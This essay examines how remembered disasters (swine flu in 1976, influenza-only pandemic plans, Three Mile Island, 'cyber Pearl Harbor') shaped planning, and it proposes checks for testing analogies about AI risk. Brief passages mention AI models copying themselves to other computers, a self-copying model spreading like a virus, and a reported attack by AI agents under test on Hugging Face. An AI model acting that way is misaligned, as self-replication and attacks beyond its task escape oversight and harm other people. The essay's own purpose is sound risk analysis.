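On 24 March Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government liable for claims, and vaccinations did not begin until 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes for a few days. The CDC, which had not warned the public beforehand, then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some would inevitably die just after an injection.

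The government stopped the campaign on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Their risk of the syndrome was about 1 in 105,000, which implies roughly 380 cases. In a real pandemic, this harm would have been small compared with the benefit of vaccination. But that autumn doctors found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

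Neustadt and Fineberg think the government could have prepared the vaccine but started the injections only after a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Some of the sceptics they interviewed claimed that their states could have planned and vaccinated within two months of such an outbreak. That claim is easy to make in hindsight, and two months might have been too slow. Still, although the memory of 1918 was a good reason to make the vaccine, it was a much weaker reason to inject it into healthy people when nobody was catching the disease.

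### Influenza plans before COVID-19

The pandemics British planners remembered were all influenza: 1918, 1957, 1968 and the mild swine flu of 2009. The government wrote its only pandemic strategy in 2011, with the swine flu fresh in mind.

The planners inferred that the next pandemic would also be influenza, and that nobody could stop it. Each round of influenza infection takes only about three days, so many of a patient's contacts are already infectious by the time officials reach them. In their strategy, the planners therefore called trying to halt the spread a waste of resources and concentrated on treating the sick. The government kept a large stockpile of drugs that work against influenza and little else.

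This left out slower-spreading diseases that testing, tracing and quarantine might contain. The government knew about them. Its 2017 risk register listed a new infectious disease separately from influenza, with up to 100 deaths expected, compared with up to 750,000 for influenza. In 2016, officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease that has spread mainly in the Middle East. The rehearsal pointed to the need for quarantine plans, but the strategy did not change.

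The first report of Britain's public inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, although a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable. When COVID-19 arrived, Jenny Harries, England's deputy chief medical officer, called Britain an "international exemplar" in preparedness (BBC, *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*). On 12 March 2020 the government stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospitals, and eleven days later it ordered a lockdown for which it had no detailed plan. The National (2024) reports an estimate of 230,000 deaths from the disease in Britain.

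The phrase "wrong pandemic" oversimplifies the failure a little. Influenza had caused four pandemics in about 90 years and coronaviruses had caused none, so planners had good reason to consider influenza the most likely threat. Their mistake was to plan only for influenza, a criticism reported in The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. Some of the damage had nothing to do with the choice of disease. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), Hallett says that the population was already in poor health and that hospitals and care services were working close to their limits in normal times. These weaknesses would have led to deaths in an influenza pandemic too, and nobody can say how many of the 230,000 deaths resulted from the comparison with influenza.

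### Three Mile Island, 1979

Before 1979, reactor designers usually took the worst possible equipment failure to be a sudden break in one of the huge pipes that carry cooling water to the reactor. No such break had ever happened, but they studied it in great detail and designed plants to survive it.

Nuclear safety planners inferred that a plant that could survive a large break in its cooling system could survive a small one. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, explained why this did not follow. A large break requires a response so fast that only automatic equipment can provide it. A small break may develop slowly, and the outcome then depends on whether the operators understand what is happening. A plant can therefore be well prepared for a large break but badly prepared for a small one.

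The designers and regulators neglected small leaks, combinations of minor faults, and the operators. A senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, told Kemeny's commission that people had seen the operator as "a force for good". People assumed that operators could only improve matters, so leaving them out of a safety analysis seemed cautious.

On 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument led the operators to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had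 started automatically. About half of the reactor's core melted, although little radiation escaped. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the accident, concluded that it would have been a minor incident without the human failures. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977 without causing serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors then warned colleagues about how operators might respond, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

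Some people had seen the danger. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) had identified both small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history on the regulator's blog. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, estimated the probabilities of many possible sequences of faults instead of starting from a single worst case. The team put the chance of a small break at about 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year, ten times the chance of a large one. Even if a small break were only a third as likely as a large one to lead to a meltdown, small breaks would still account for more than three times as many meltdowns.

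The study had little influence before the accident, partly because of its own faults. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised its method but called some of its calculations "indefensible" and found that its summary understated their uncertainty. Two months before the accident, the NRC accepted the review and told its staff to use such methods with caution. The criticism of the total risk estimate was fair. But showing that small breaks deserve more attention takes much less precision than calculating the chance of a meltdown, so the regulators could have acted on the ranking while doubting the total.

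### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor without warning and killed about 2,400 people. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton trace how Americans used the memory of the attack to talk about computer security between 1991 and 2016. Leon Panetta, then Secretary of Defense, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in a well-known 2012 speech.

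Those who warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted that an enemy would one day use computers to attack power stations, railways or water supplies, causing physical destruction and deaths in a single blow. Lawson and Middleton found that the phrase kept this meaning for 25 years. Government officials were its main source, and journalists mostly repeated their claims uncritically, even though the officials often offered little evidence and did not make clear who would attack.

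The phrase left out theft, extortion, espionage and political interference, which do their damage through many intrusions instead of one. In 2015 the American government disclosed that intruders had copied background-check records on 21.5 million people. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and had them published during the presidential election. The following year WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands payment, forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In 2024 Americans reported more than $16 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI. Hackers have also attacked physical systems. In December 2015 they cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours.

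After 2016 many commentators argued that the fixation on Pearl Harbor had left the United States watching for the wrong danger. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in the other three cases. Lawson and Middleton studied what people said in public, and a speech about one danger doesn't show that intelligence agencies ignored the others. Measures against the large attack, such as fixing software flaws and keeping backups, also protect against extortion. The large attack may still come, or it may not have happened partly because governments prepared for it or feared retaliation.

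### How a comparison shapes a decision

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the international relations scholar Yuen Foong Khong offers an explanation for such mistakes. He argues that leaders use a comparison with the past to decide, before they have weighed the evidence, what kind of situation they face, what is at stake and what they should do. The comparison then influences how they judge their options, by suggesting which would succeed, which would be morally right and which would be dangerous. Leaders also tend to interpret new information so that it fits the comparison.

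The swine flu decisions match this description fairly well. With 1918 in mind, officials saw four cases in an army camp as the possible start of a pandemic that could kill a million people, and concluded that everyone should be vaccinated. A phrase such as "Manhattan Project 2" can have the same effect. It presents AI development as a race for military dominance that a large government programme would win, although none of this follows from evidence about AI.

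Khong studies President Lyndon Johnson's decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and then to send large numbers of ground troops to the South. He read records of the private discussions and interviewed some of the participants. In private, they compared Vietnam most often with Korea, where American troops had driven back an invasion from the north after 1950. The comparison implied that the war in Vietnam was aggression by one state against another rather than a civil war, that the spread of communism was at stake, and that American troops could win. Korea was also a warning, because China had joined that war when American forces approached its border.

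One objection is that leaders decide first and look for a historical comparison afterwards. Khong replies that the officials relied on the Korea comparison in private, where they had no public to persuade, and that it explains details of their decisions that other explanations don't. Wanting to contain communism would have equally justified harsher options, such as heavy bombing from the start. Johnson instead increased the bombing gradually and kept American ground troops out of North Vietnam, as we would expect from someone who remembered China's intervention in Korea.

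The reply is persuasive about why Johnson chose one form of war over another, but less so about why he went to war at all. People use arguments to win over colleagues as well as voters, so a comparison in a private memorandum may still be a justification. Officials had also been warned about the comparison with Korea. In October 1964 George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, wrote that South Korea had had a stable government and the support of the United Nations, and that the attack on it had been an open invasion across a border. South Vietnam was different, and Ball thought France's defeat there in 1954 was a better guide. His colleagues did not accept this. Their response fits Khong's claim that such comparisons are hard to dislodge, but they might have responded the same way if they had already made up their minds.

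### Disasters that taught the right lesson

Writers on bad analogies choose cases like these because they ended badly, so the cases are weak evidence of how often remembering a disaster helps. COVID-19 also provides examples of success. SARS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and the government set up a permanent command centre for epidemics the following year. On 31 December 2019, when Chinese officials had reported only a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. Wang, Ng and Brook (2020), in *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan*, counted at least 124 measures that the government took in the five weeks to 24 February.

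South Korea learned from its 2015 MERS outbreak, which began with one infected traveller and killed 38 people. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and use phone and payment records to trace contacts. In January 2020 it asked companies to develop a test for the new coronavirus, and it approved the first one within about a week.

| | Remembered epidemic | COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020 | Deaths per million people |
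|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS | 7 | 0.3 |
| South Korea | MERS | About 900 | About 17 |
| Britain | Influenza | More than 70,000 | More than 1,000 |

The memory of SARS or MERS can't explain the whole difference, since it was neither necessary for a good response nor enough to produce one. Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, which made it easier to control who entered. New Zealand had the same advantage. Its plan was written for influenza, but its government changed course in March 2020 after evidence from China showed that containment could work, and the country recorded 25 deaths that year. Canada had lost 44 people to SARS, and an official commission had urged it to protect health workers without waiting for scientific certainty, yet it was short of masks in 2020 and recorded more than 15,000 deaths.

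The Asian governments were also lucky in which disease arrived. South Korean officials had prepared for another MERS outbreak, and the next pandemic was caused by another coronavirus. A severe influenza pandemic might have spread too fast for their contact tracers, and Britain's stockpile of drugs would have been useful. Commentators might then have said that South Korea had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

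But luck explains only part of their success. A laboratory that can quickly develop a test for one virus can usually do so for another, and masks protect against many infections. South Korea would have lost little by preparing both, even if no outbreak had come. The 1976 vaccine, by contrast, worked against only one kind of virus, and nobody could undo an injection. New Zealand's example also shows that planners who start from the wrong comparison can still recover if they watch for evidence against it. Alexander had asked for this in 1976, when he wanted to know what evidence would make the government change course.

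Lessons from a past disaster can also outlast their usefulness. SARS killed 299 people in Hong Kong, and the city kept COVID-19 deaths very low for two years with masks, quarantine and strict border controls. This success probably made vaccination seem less urgent, and most people over 80 were still unvaccinated when the Omicron variant got past these measures in early 2022. About 9,000 people died within a few months.

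For planners, the choice of past disaster can matter as much as whether they use one. In the 1960s the designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer at another company, argued that its plant at Onagawa should allow for the far larger tsunami of 869, which was recorded in chronicles, and the company built the plant almost 15 metres above sea level. In March 2011 waves of about 13 metres struck Onagawa, which was closer to the earthquake, and its reactors shut down safely. The tsunami flooded the Fukushima plant, and three reactors melted down. Both companies had reasoned from a past tsunami, but Fukushima's designers, like the people Kates studied on American flood plains, took a recent event as the limit of what could happen.

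### What a fair count would need

A list of famous failures can mislead even if every case on it is accurate. In a made-up example, planners make 200 decisions, half of them with a remembered disaster in mind.

| | Ended badly | Ended well |
|---|---|---|
| Planners relied on a remembered disaster | 10 | 90 |
| Planners did not | 20 | 80 |

A historian who collects only the decisions in the upper left-hand cell has ten true stories about misleading comparisons. Yet in this example, planners who relied on a past disaster failed half as often as the others. Real planners who did so might have failed more often, but nobody appears to have collected the figures. The failures described above therefore show that a remembered disaster can mislead competent people, but not that they would have done better without one.

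To find out whether historical comparisons have misled planners, researchers would have to choose which decisions to study before looking at how they turned out, for example by taking the plans for every danger listed in several countries' risk registers over 20 years. People who did not know the outcomes would then have to judge from the original documents whether each plan relied on a past case. Records of successful plans would be harder to find, because a plan that works seldom leads to a public inquiry. Some plans could not be scored, because the danger they were meant for never arrived.

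The researchers would also have to judge each plan by what the planners could have known at the time. A 20 per cent chance of a pandemic is a good reason to prepare, even though the preparations will prove unnecessary four times in five. By this standard, ordering the swine flu vaccine in March 1976 was probably a sound decision, but starting the injections in October, after more than seven months without another outbreak, is much harder to defend.

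## How can one check whether an analogy misleads?

Nobody knows how often historical comparisons help planners, but people will keep making them, so a particular comparison is worth testing before relying on it. Eight checks are useful, some taking a few minutes and others weeks. Researchers have tested several of these checks on students, investors and forecasters, but apparently not on claims about AI catastrophe.

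### Write out the causal link

Write the analogy as four sentences:

1. In the source, A led to B.
2. It did so through a mechanism that you can name.
3. The target also has A.
4. The same mechanism could work in the target, and no known difference prevents it.

One can then check directly whether the same mechanism exists in AI. For example, controls on uranium work because every bomb needs its own supply, but a copied AI model doesn't need its own training chips.

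When people explain an analogy, they often leave out the mechanism that the two cases share. *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) describes an earlier experiment in which people read two stories and wrote down how the stories were similar. In some pairs, both stories had the same kind of solution, but 60 per cent of people did not mention any part of what made them analogous. Those who did were much more likely to solve a new problem of the same kind. This suggests that naming the mechanism helps, though the people who noticed it may have been better at puzzles to begin with.

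Explaining why an analogy is good can also make it seem better than it is. Sieck and colleagues gave 72 students a story about a hawk that offers her feathers to a hunter, who promises never to shoot at hawks again. In a story with the same structure, a country under attack sells its neighbour computers, and the neighbour promises peace. In another, with only superficial similarities, an eagle gives away her feathers and is then killed by a crossbow bolt that carries them. Students who wrote down reasons before judging such pairs rated the matches higher than other students did, and were worse at telling deep similarities from superficial ones, probably because superficial similarities are easier to put into words. So it is safer to write one sentence about the mechanism than a page about everything the two cases share.

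### List what you know and what you presume

Richard Neustadt, who co-wrote the study of the swine flu decisions, and the historian Ernest May taught officials to use history more carefully. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) recommends that before discussing what to do, people list what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. They should then list the similarities and differences for each analogy. Donato (2024) reports in *A Framework for Foresight* that May thought a group should keep talking if it could not find at least three of each.

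The lists for the claim that a self-copying AI model would spread like a virus might begin like this:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Some models have copied themselves to another computer when researchers told them to | How long a copy would last before somebody removed it | Security updates would reach most devices too late |

The book's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy and his advisers compared an air strike on Cuba with the attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade him not to strike without warning. They also considered the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade but dropped them as less instructive. Even so, they made assumptions that a list might have exposed. Daily Kos' *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015) recounts from the book that Kennedy likened the Soviet missiles to the United States suddenly putting missiles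 in Turkey, which he said would be "goddamn dangerous". His adviser McGeorge Bundy replied that the United States had done so.

This is weak evidence for the method. Neustadt and May chose the case themselves, and their book appeared 24 years later, so Kennedy's advisers could not have been following it. When they surveyed their former students, the most popular exercise was tracing the history of the organisations involved rather than listing likenesses and differences. The number of differences also matters less than whether any of them breaks the causal link, as the example of microbes on Mars showed.

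Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new fact would change your mind. They call this "Alexander's question" after Russell Alexander, who had asked the swine flu experts something similar. In a fuller version, Neustadt and Fineberg ask what evidence would change the plan, when, why, and what the new plan would be. An AI company might answer, "If two years of monitoring find no attempt to steal our models, we will move part of the security budget to preventing misuse."

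President Ford had set no such conditions in March 1976, so when his officials told him that summer that a pandemic was still possible, he had no grounds for changing course. Neustadt and Fineberg think that estimating probabilities might work even better than Alexander's question, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. But the health officials thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a guess, and were proud of refusing. Alexander's question is easier to get answered, but it helps less if the deciding evidence would be the catastrophe itself.

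### Look for a similar case that ended differently

One can check an analogy by looking for another case that shares the similarity the argument relies on but had the opposite outcome. If the new case is as similar to AI as the old one, the analogy doesn't show which outcome to expect. For example, governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which might suggest that they can slow the spread of dangerous AI models, but the United States largely failed to slow the spread of encryption.

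Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, describes how the US government tried to restrict encryption. Before the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government needed encryption. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to end public funding for such research. For the next two decades the government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. This probably slowed its spread, but determined users got it anyway, and American companies lost business to foreign competitors. The restrictions also encouraged companies to build in weak encryption, which left flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

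Nuclear weapons and encryption both had military value, and in both cases a government wanted to restrict them, but the controls had different results. Those similarities therefore can't show whether controls on AI will work. Comparing the two cases still helps identify what made the difference. Nuclear weapons need material that is scarce and hard to make, while people can copy encryption software for almost nothing. Comparing Barnett's golden retriever with the chimpanzee similarly shows that the outcome depends on what training changes.

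There is some evidence that this kind of exercise reduces bias. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on whether it deters murder. Participants still favoured the studies they agreed with when told to be fair and unbiased, but not when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

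The check has two weaknesses. Someone determined to dismiss an analogy can always find a contrary case that is only superficially similar, so the contrary case must also pass the test of the causal link. A contrary case also can't refute a claim that something is possible, just as the example of a gentle retriever doesn't show that chimpanzees are safe.

### Ask experts for several analogies each

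The method of structured analogies draws on many cases, whereas people usually argue from the first one that comes to mind. Each expert in a group lists as many similar cases as they can, rates how similar each one is to the situation being forecast, and says which outcome it suggests. Someone else then derives a forecast from their answers. For example, an organiser might ask ten arms control experts whether the United States and China will inspect each other's data centres by 2030, and which past negotiations they are basing their answers on.

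*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested the use of structured analogies by asking experts to predict what the parties to eight conflicts would decide. Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time, according to innovations-report's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

| Who made the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Experts using their own judgement | 32% |
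| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Those who thought of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The improvement from 32 to 46 per cent is large, but more than half of the forecasts were still wrong. The 60 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because nobody assigned these experts to their group. They may already have known more, or the conflicts for which they could think of analogies may have been easier to forecast. Working together did not make the experts more accurate.

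Experts' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that, among forecasts experts made without the method, 68 high-confidence ones were right 28 per cent of the time and 35 low-confidence ones 41 per cent. This is a reason not to give the most certain expert the most weight. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, people who role-played the conflicts predicted 62 per cent of the decisions correctly, compared with 45 per cent for structured analogies.

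A later test, reported by Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2015) in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events*, was less encouraging for structured analogies. Participants forecast the impact of events such as conflicts and epidemics. Structured analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 per cent over unaided judgement, compared with 22.3 per cent for the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's, and 40.6 per cent for groups that talked to each other. Discussion helped in this study but not in the earlier one, perhaps because participants here estimated the size of an impact rather than predicting which of a few decisions somebody would make.

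For AI, the method is most promising for predicting how governments and companies will behave, because experts can have direct experience of similar negotiations. Nobody has direct experience of anything very close to losing control of a superintelligent system.

### Count a whole class of cases

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which something happened. To use one, a forecaster chooses a reference class, finds out how all its cases ended, and starts from that result. *The outside view*, a text on business decisions, recommends adjusting it only cautiously for whatever is special about the new case. This helps because people who imagine a plan in detail tend to be too optimistic. In an example from LessWrong's *Outside view*, Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and finished 1 day before it.

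Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that private-equity investors made better decisions with a reference class than with a few familiar analogies. They also developed a method, similarity-based forecasting, that gives more weight to cases that are more like the target. If case i had the outcome yᵢ and people rate its similarity to the target as sᵢ, a simple version is

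forecast = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Lovallo and his colleagues tested the outside view on film revenues by comparing each new film with a class of 40 others. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, he recalls that they could forecast ticket sales from little more than a poster and a line or two of description.

Suppose two analysts want to know how long a country would keep its lead after building a much more powerful AI system. They look at how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to catch up with each other. The similarity ratings in this example are invented.

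| Technology | Years until the rival caught up | Similarity, analyst A | Similarity, analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Satellite | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Forecast | | 3.2 years | 1.4 years |

Analyst A thinks AI is like a secret weapon. Analyst B thinks it is like a satellite, which both countries had publicly announced they would build. The formula shows why they disagree, but not who is right. Three cases are far too few, and a real reference class would have to include technologies where the rival never caught up.

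People disagree even more about which reference class to use. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato defends a belief about the soul by pointing to a pattern in other natural processes. His opponent objects that these processes work in entirely different ways. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who studied such forecasts, generalised over cases almost as alike as flips of the same coin. Plato replies that anyone who wants to escape a base rate can always find something special about their own case.

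Both have a point, and the same dispute comes up with AI. None of the inventions in the class that people feared would end the world did so, but in the class of species that met a more capable competitor, many went extinct. The cases in both classes work differently from AI, so neither rate is a good estimate. One can address Plato's complaint by choosing several classes before looking up their results and then reporting all of them. If the rates are far apart, their range summarizes the history better than their average.

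A large forecasting tournament provides some evidence that ordinary people can learn to use reference classes. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that less than an hour of training made forecasters 6 to 11 per cent more accurate in each of four years. The training also covered other techniques, so reference classes account for only part of the benefit. The tournament's questions were about events within a year or so, for which base rates are much easier to find than for a catastrophe that has never happened.

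### Compare the scenarios with a broad list

One can check an analogy by writing down the few scenarios it usually brings to mind, comparing them with a list of risks that somebody compiled for another purpose, and asking whether each missing entry is missing for a good reason. The best-known list for AI is the MIT AI Risk Repository, published in 2024 by Peter Slattery and colleagues, who collected 777 descriptions of risks from 43 earlier documents and sorted them into seven domains and 23 narrower categories. Someone who thinks of AI as a pathogen might notice from this list, for example, that their scenarios leave out people who rely too heavily on AI advice.

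Slattery and colleagues found that the documents mentioned only 34 per cent of the categories on average, and that none mentioned them all. Experts who list AI risks therefore usually leave out most of what other experts include. The repository also lacked a category for risks from AI systems that interact with each other until its compilers added one in 2025. Most of the cascades in the blackout comparison would belong in that category.

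Because any list may be incomplete, some probability should go to failures that nobody has named. The people who saw the shortened fault trees gave these far too little. For ordinary incidents, a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a rough figure:

P(next incident is of a new type) ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of incidents so far

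If a regulator has recorded 200 AI incidents, and 12 of them are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next is of a new type is about 12/200, or 6 per cent. This estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A catastrophe may come from a different one, because more capable AI systems could fail in ways that today's systems can't, so 6 per cent would probably be too low.

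A list can also mislead, because the number of entries in a category shows how often people have written about that kind of risk, not how likely it is. The repository is better for finding what a plan omits than for deciding how much to spend on each item.

### Delete the analogy

One can check an analogy by removing every sentence that mentions the thing AI is compared to and seeing whether the rest still supports the conclusion. For example, someone might argue that AI companies should guard their models because thieves could copy them, as Soviet spies copied the plans for the bomb. The argument is still good without the spies, since a stolen model is as useful to the thief as to its owner. But if someone's only argument that AI progress will explode is that chain reactions do, removing the comparison leaves no support for the conclusion.

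A conclusion that loses its support when the analogy is removed isn't necessarily false. When an analogy is used to show that something is possible, the source case is the evidence, so removing it will leave a gap. As Manheim pointed out, the same is true of forecasts about AI systems that don't exist yet. The check shows how much the conclusion depends on the analogy, and therefore how carefully to examine the analogy.

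Checking an analogy alone is hard, because it can influence people after they have rejected it. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them made-up scores. After learning that the scores meant nothing, students with high scores still rated their own ability higher than students with low scores did. A colleague who has never heard the analogy is a better judge of whether the argument is convincing without it.

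### Make a prediction and score it

If an analogy is right, it should imply a prediction that people can check before a catastrophe. Its proponents can record that prediction with a date and a probability. For example, someone who thinks self-copying AI would spread like a virus might give a 70 per cent chance that the first such model to get loose will be running on at least ten times as many devices after a month as after a week.

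One way to score a prediction is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the model fails to spread that fast, the forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.49, while a sceptic who gave 30 per cent scores 0.09. One result could be luck, so only a series of predictions can show whether the analogy helps.

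People who make predictions without numbers can avoid admitting that they were wrong. In the 1960s Kennedy predicted that "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have" nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but, as Vermeer notes, only ten countries have ever acquired them. Because Kennedy said "may", his prediction was not strictly false. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

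Kennedy's forecast also shows that the lesson drawn from an analogy can change. In 1963, a comparison with nuclear weapons would have suggested that dangerous technologies spread quickly, but today it suggests that they can spread slowly.

Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right, are good at estimating the chance of rain. People who make predictions about AI can get similar feedback only on events that happen fairly often. An analogy with viruses might accurately predict how small, clumsy models spread and still be wrong about a capable model that changes its tactics.

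### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer tries to match different kinds of AI to different precedents instead of looking for one that fits them all. He compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by how risky they were, whether they had both civilian and military uses, how hard it was for newcomers to develop them, and whether governments could control a physical part of them. He then considers three possibilities for generative AI.

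| What AI turns out to be like | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Very risky, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology |
| Hardly risky | The internet |
| Very risky, but easy for newcomers to develop | Genetic engineering, with encryption as a warning |

Vermeer's analysis is more careful than most proposals because it states the conditions under which each comparison would hold. He explains clearly that nuclear controls worked mainly by tracking physical things such as uranium, and says the nuclear model will be of limited use if AI has no equivalent. He also lists similarities and differences. May recommended three of each, but Vermeer gives that many only for genetic engineering. For the internet he lists two similarities and one difference, though the difference is important because nobody thought at first that the internet would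 threaten human safety.

The report does less well when we look for other cases that fit the conditions for its nuclear model. Vermeer acknowledges in a footnote that automated vehicles could also fit them. Countries regulate vehicles with safety standards and recalls, not with an international inspectorate, so meeting the conditions doesn't show that AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

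Genetic engineering also provides cases with different outcomes. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments with DNA until about 140 people, most of them researchers, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, despite rules against it. Vermeer attributes the difference to consensus. The scientists of the 1970s were a small community discussing technical risks, while editing embryos raises ethical questions on which many more people disagree. This explanation is plausible, but consensus is hard to measure except by whether people kept to the rules. Four technologies are also too small a reference class to test it. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models, and partly because they differed from each other.

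An AI model can also move from one row of the table to another. A model that costs a billion dollars to train belongs in the first row, but it moves to the last once somebody publishes its weights. A government that had chosen the nuclear precedent would then have the wrong controls. Vermeer warns against relying on control of software or weights. This warning follows from how easily they can be copied, so it would hold even without the history of encryption. Overall, the report gives better reasons for rejecting a precedent than for adopting one.

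### Which checks to use in an hour or a month

With an hour, it makes sense to begin with the check that might make the others unnecessary:

1. Delete the analogy (5 minutes). If the conclusion still has good support, argue from that support and stop here.
2. Write out the causal link and look for it in AI (20 minutes). If you can't name a mechanism, use the analogy only as an illustration.
3. Look for a similar case that ended differently (15 minutes).
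4. Read through the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository and note what the analogy leaves out (10 minutes).
5. Write down what evidence would change your mind, and by when (10 minutes).

With a month, one can go through the same steps in the first two days, add the lists of what is known, unclear and presumed, and then choose several reference classes before anyone looks up how their cases ended. Collecting the cases may take less time than people expect. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former special-forces officer, compiled 53 counterinsurgencies that resembled the war in Iraq, with their strategies and outcomes. *Bias busters* (Koller and Lovallo, 2018) reports that he did it alone in little more than 36 hours.

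While one person collects cases, another can write to experts and ask for structured analogies. The experts should answer separately at first, so that the most confident one doesn't sway the others. Because the evidence on discussion is mixed, they should wait until the third week to discuss their answers. In the last week, the team should compare the results with the list of hazards, set aside some probability for hazards it omits, and turn the analogy into five or ten dated predictions. Someone who didn't propose the analogy should keep and score the predictions.

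## Does history show that an AI disaster would bring strong regulation?

People often cite past disasters to argue that a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event, would lead governments to adopt binding rules on AI. They call such an event a "Hiroshima" or a "Chernobyl" for AI. Geoffrey Hinton predicted one in an interview with *The Guardian* on 3 November 2026. According to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*, his examples were an AI-enabled cyberattack on the power supply and an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekanın babası Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı uyardı* reports that Hinton likened this attack to the Three Mile Island accident and expects an AI equivalent of Chernobyl by the end of 2027.

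Hinton said only that such an event might make people pay attention. Some AI executives seem to expect it to bring new rules. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* summarises an October Axios story in which executives saw little chance of regulation for now but wanted to influence what lawmakers would consider after a serious incident. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a repost of the story, adds that a Democratic aide cited the parties' cooperation during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis.

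Others doubt that a disaster would lead to sensible rules. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist quoted in Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, fears that a disaster could make people abandon AI, as he says they abandoned the airship after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. The American and Chinese researchers in Flash's *Σήμα κινδύνου από κορυφαίους ερευνητές για καταστροφές επιπέδου Τσέρνομπιλ* worry that the rules would be too harsh and hold back useful applications. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any American law uncertain while one party controls Congress and the other the White House.

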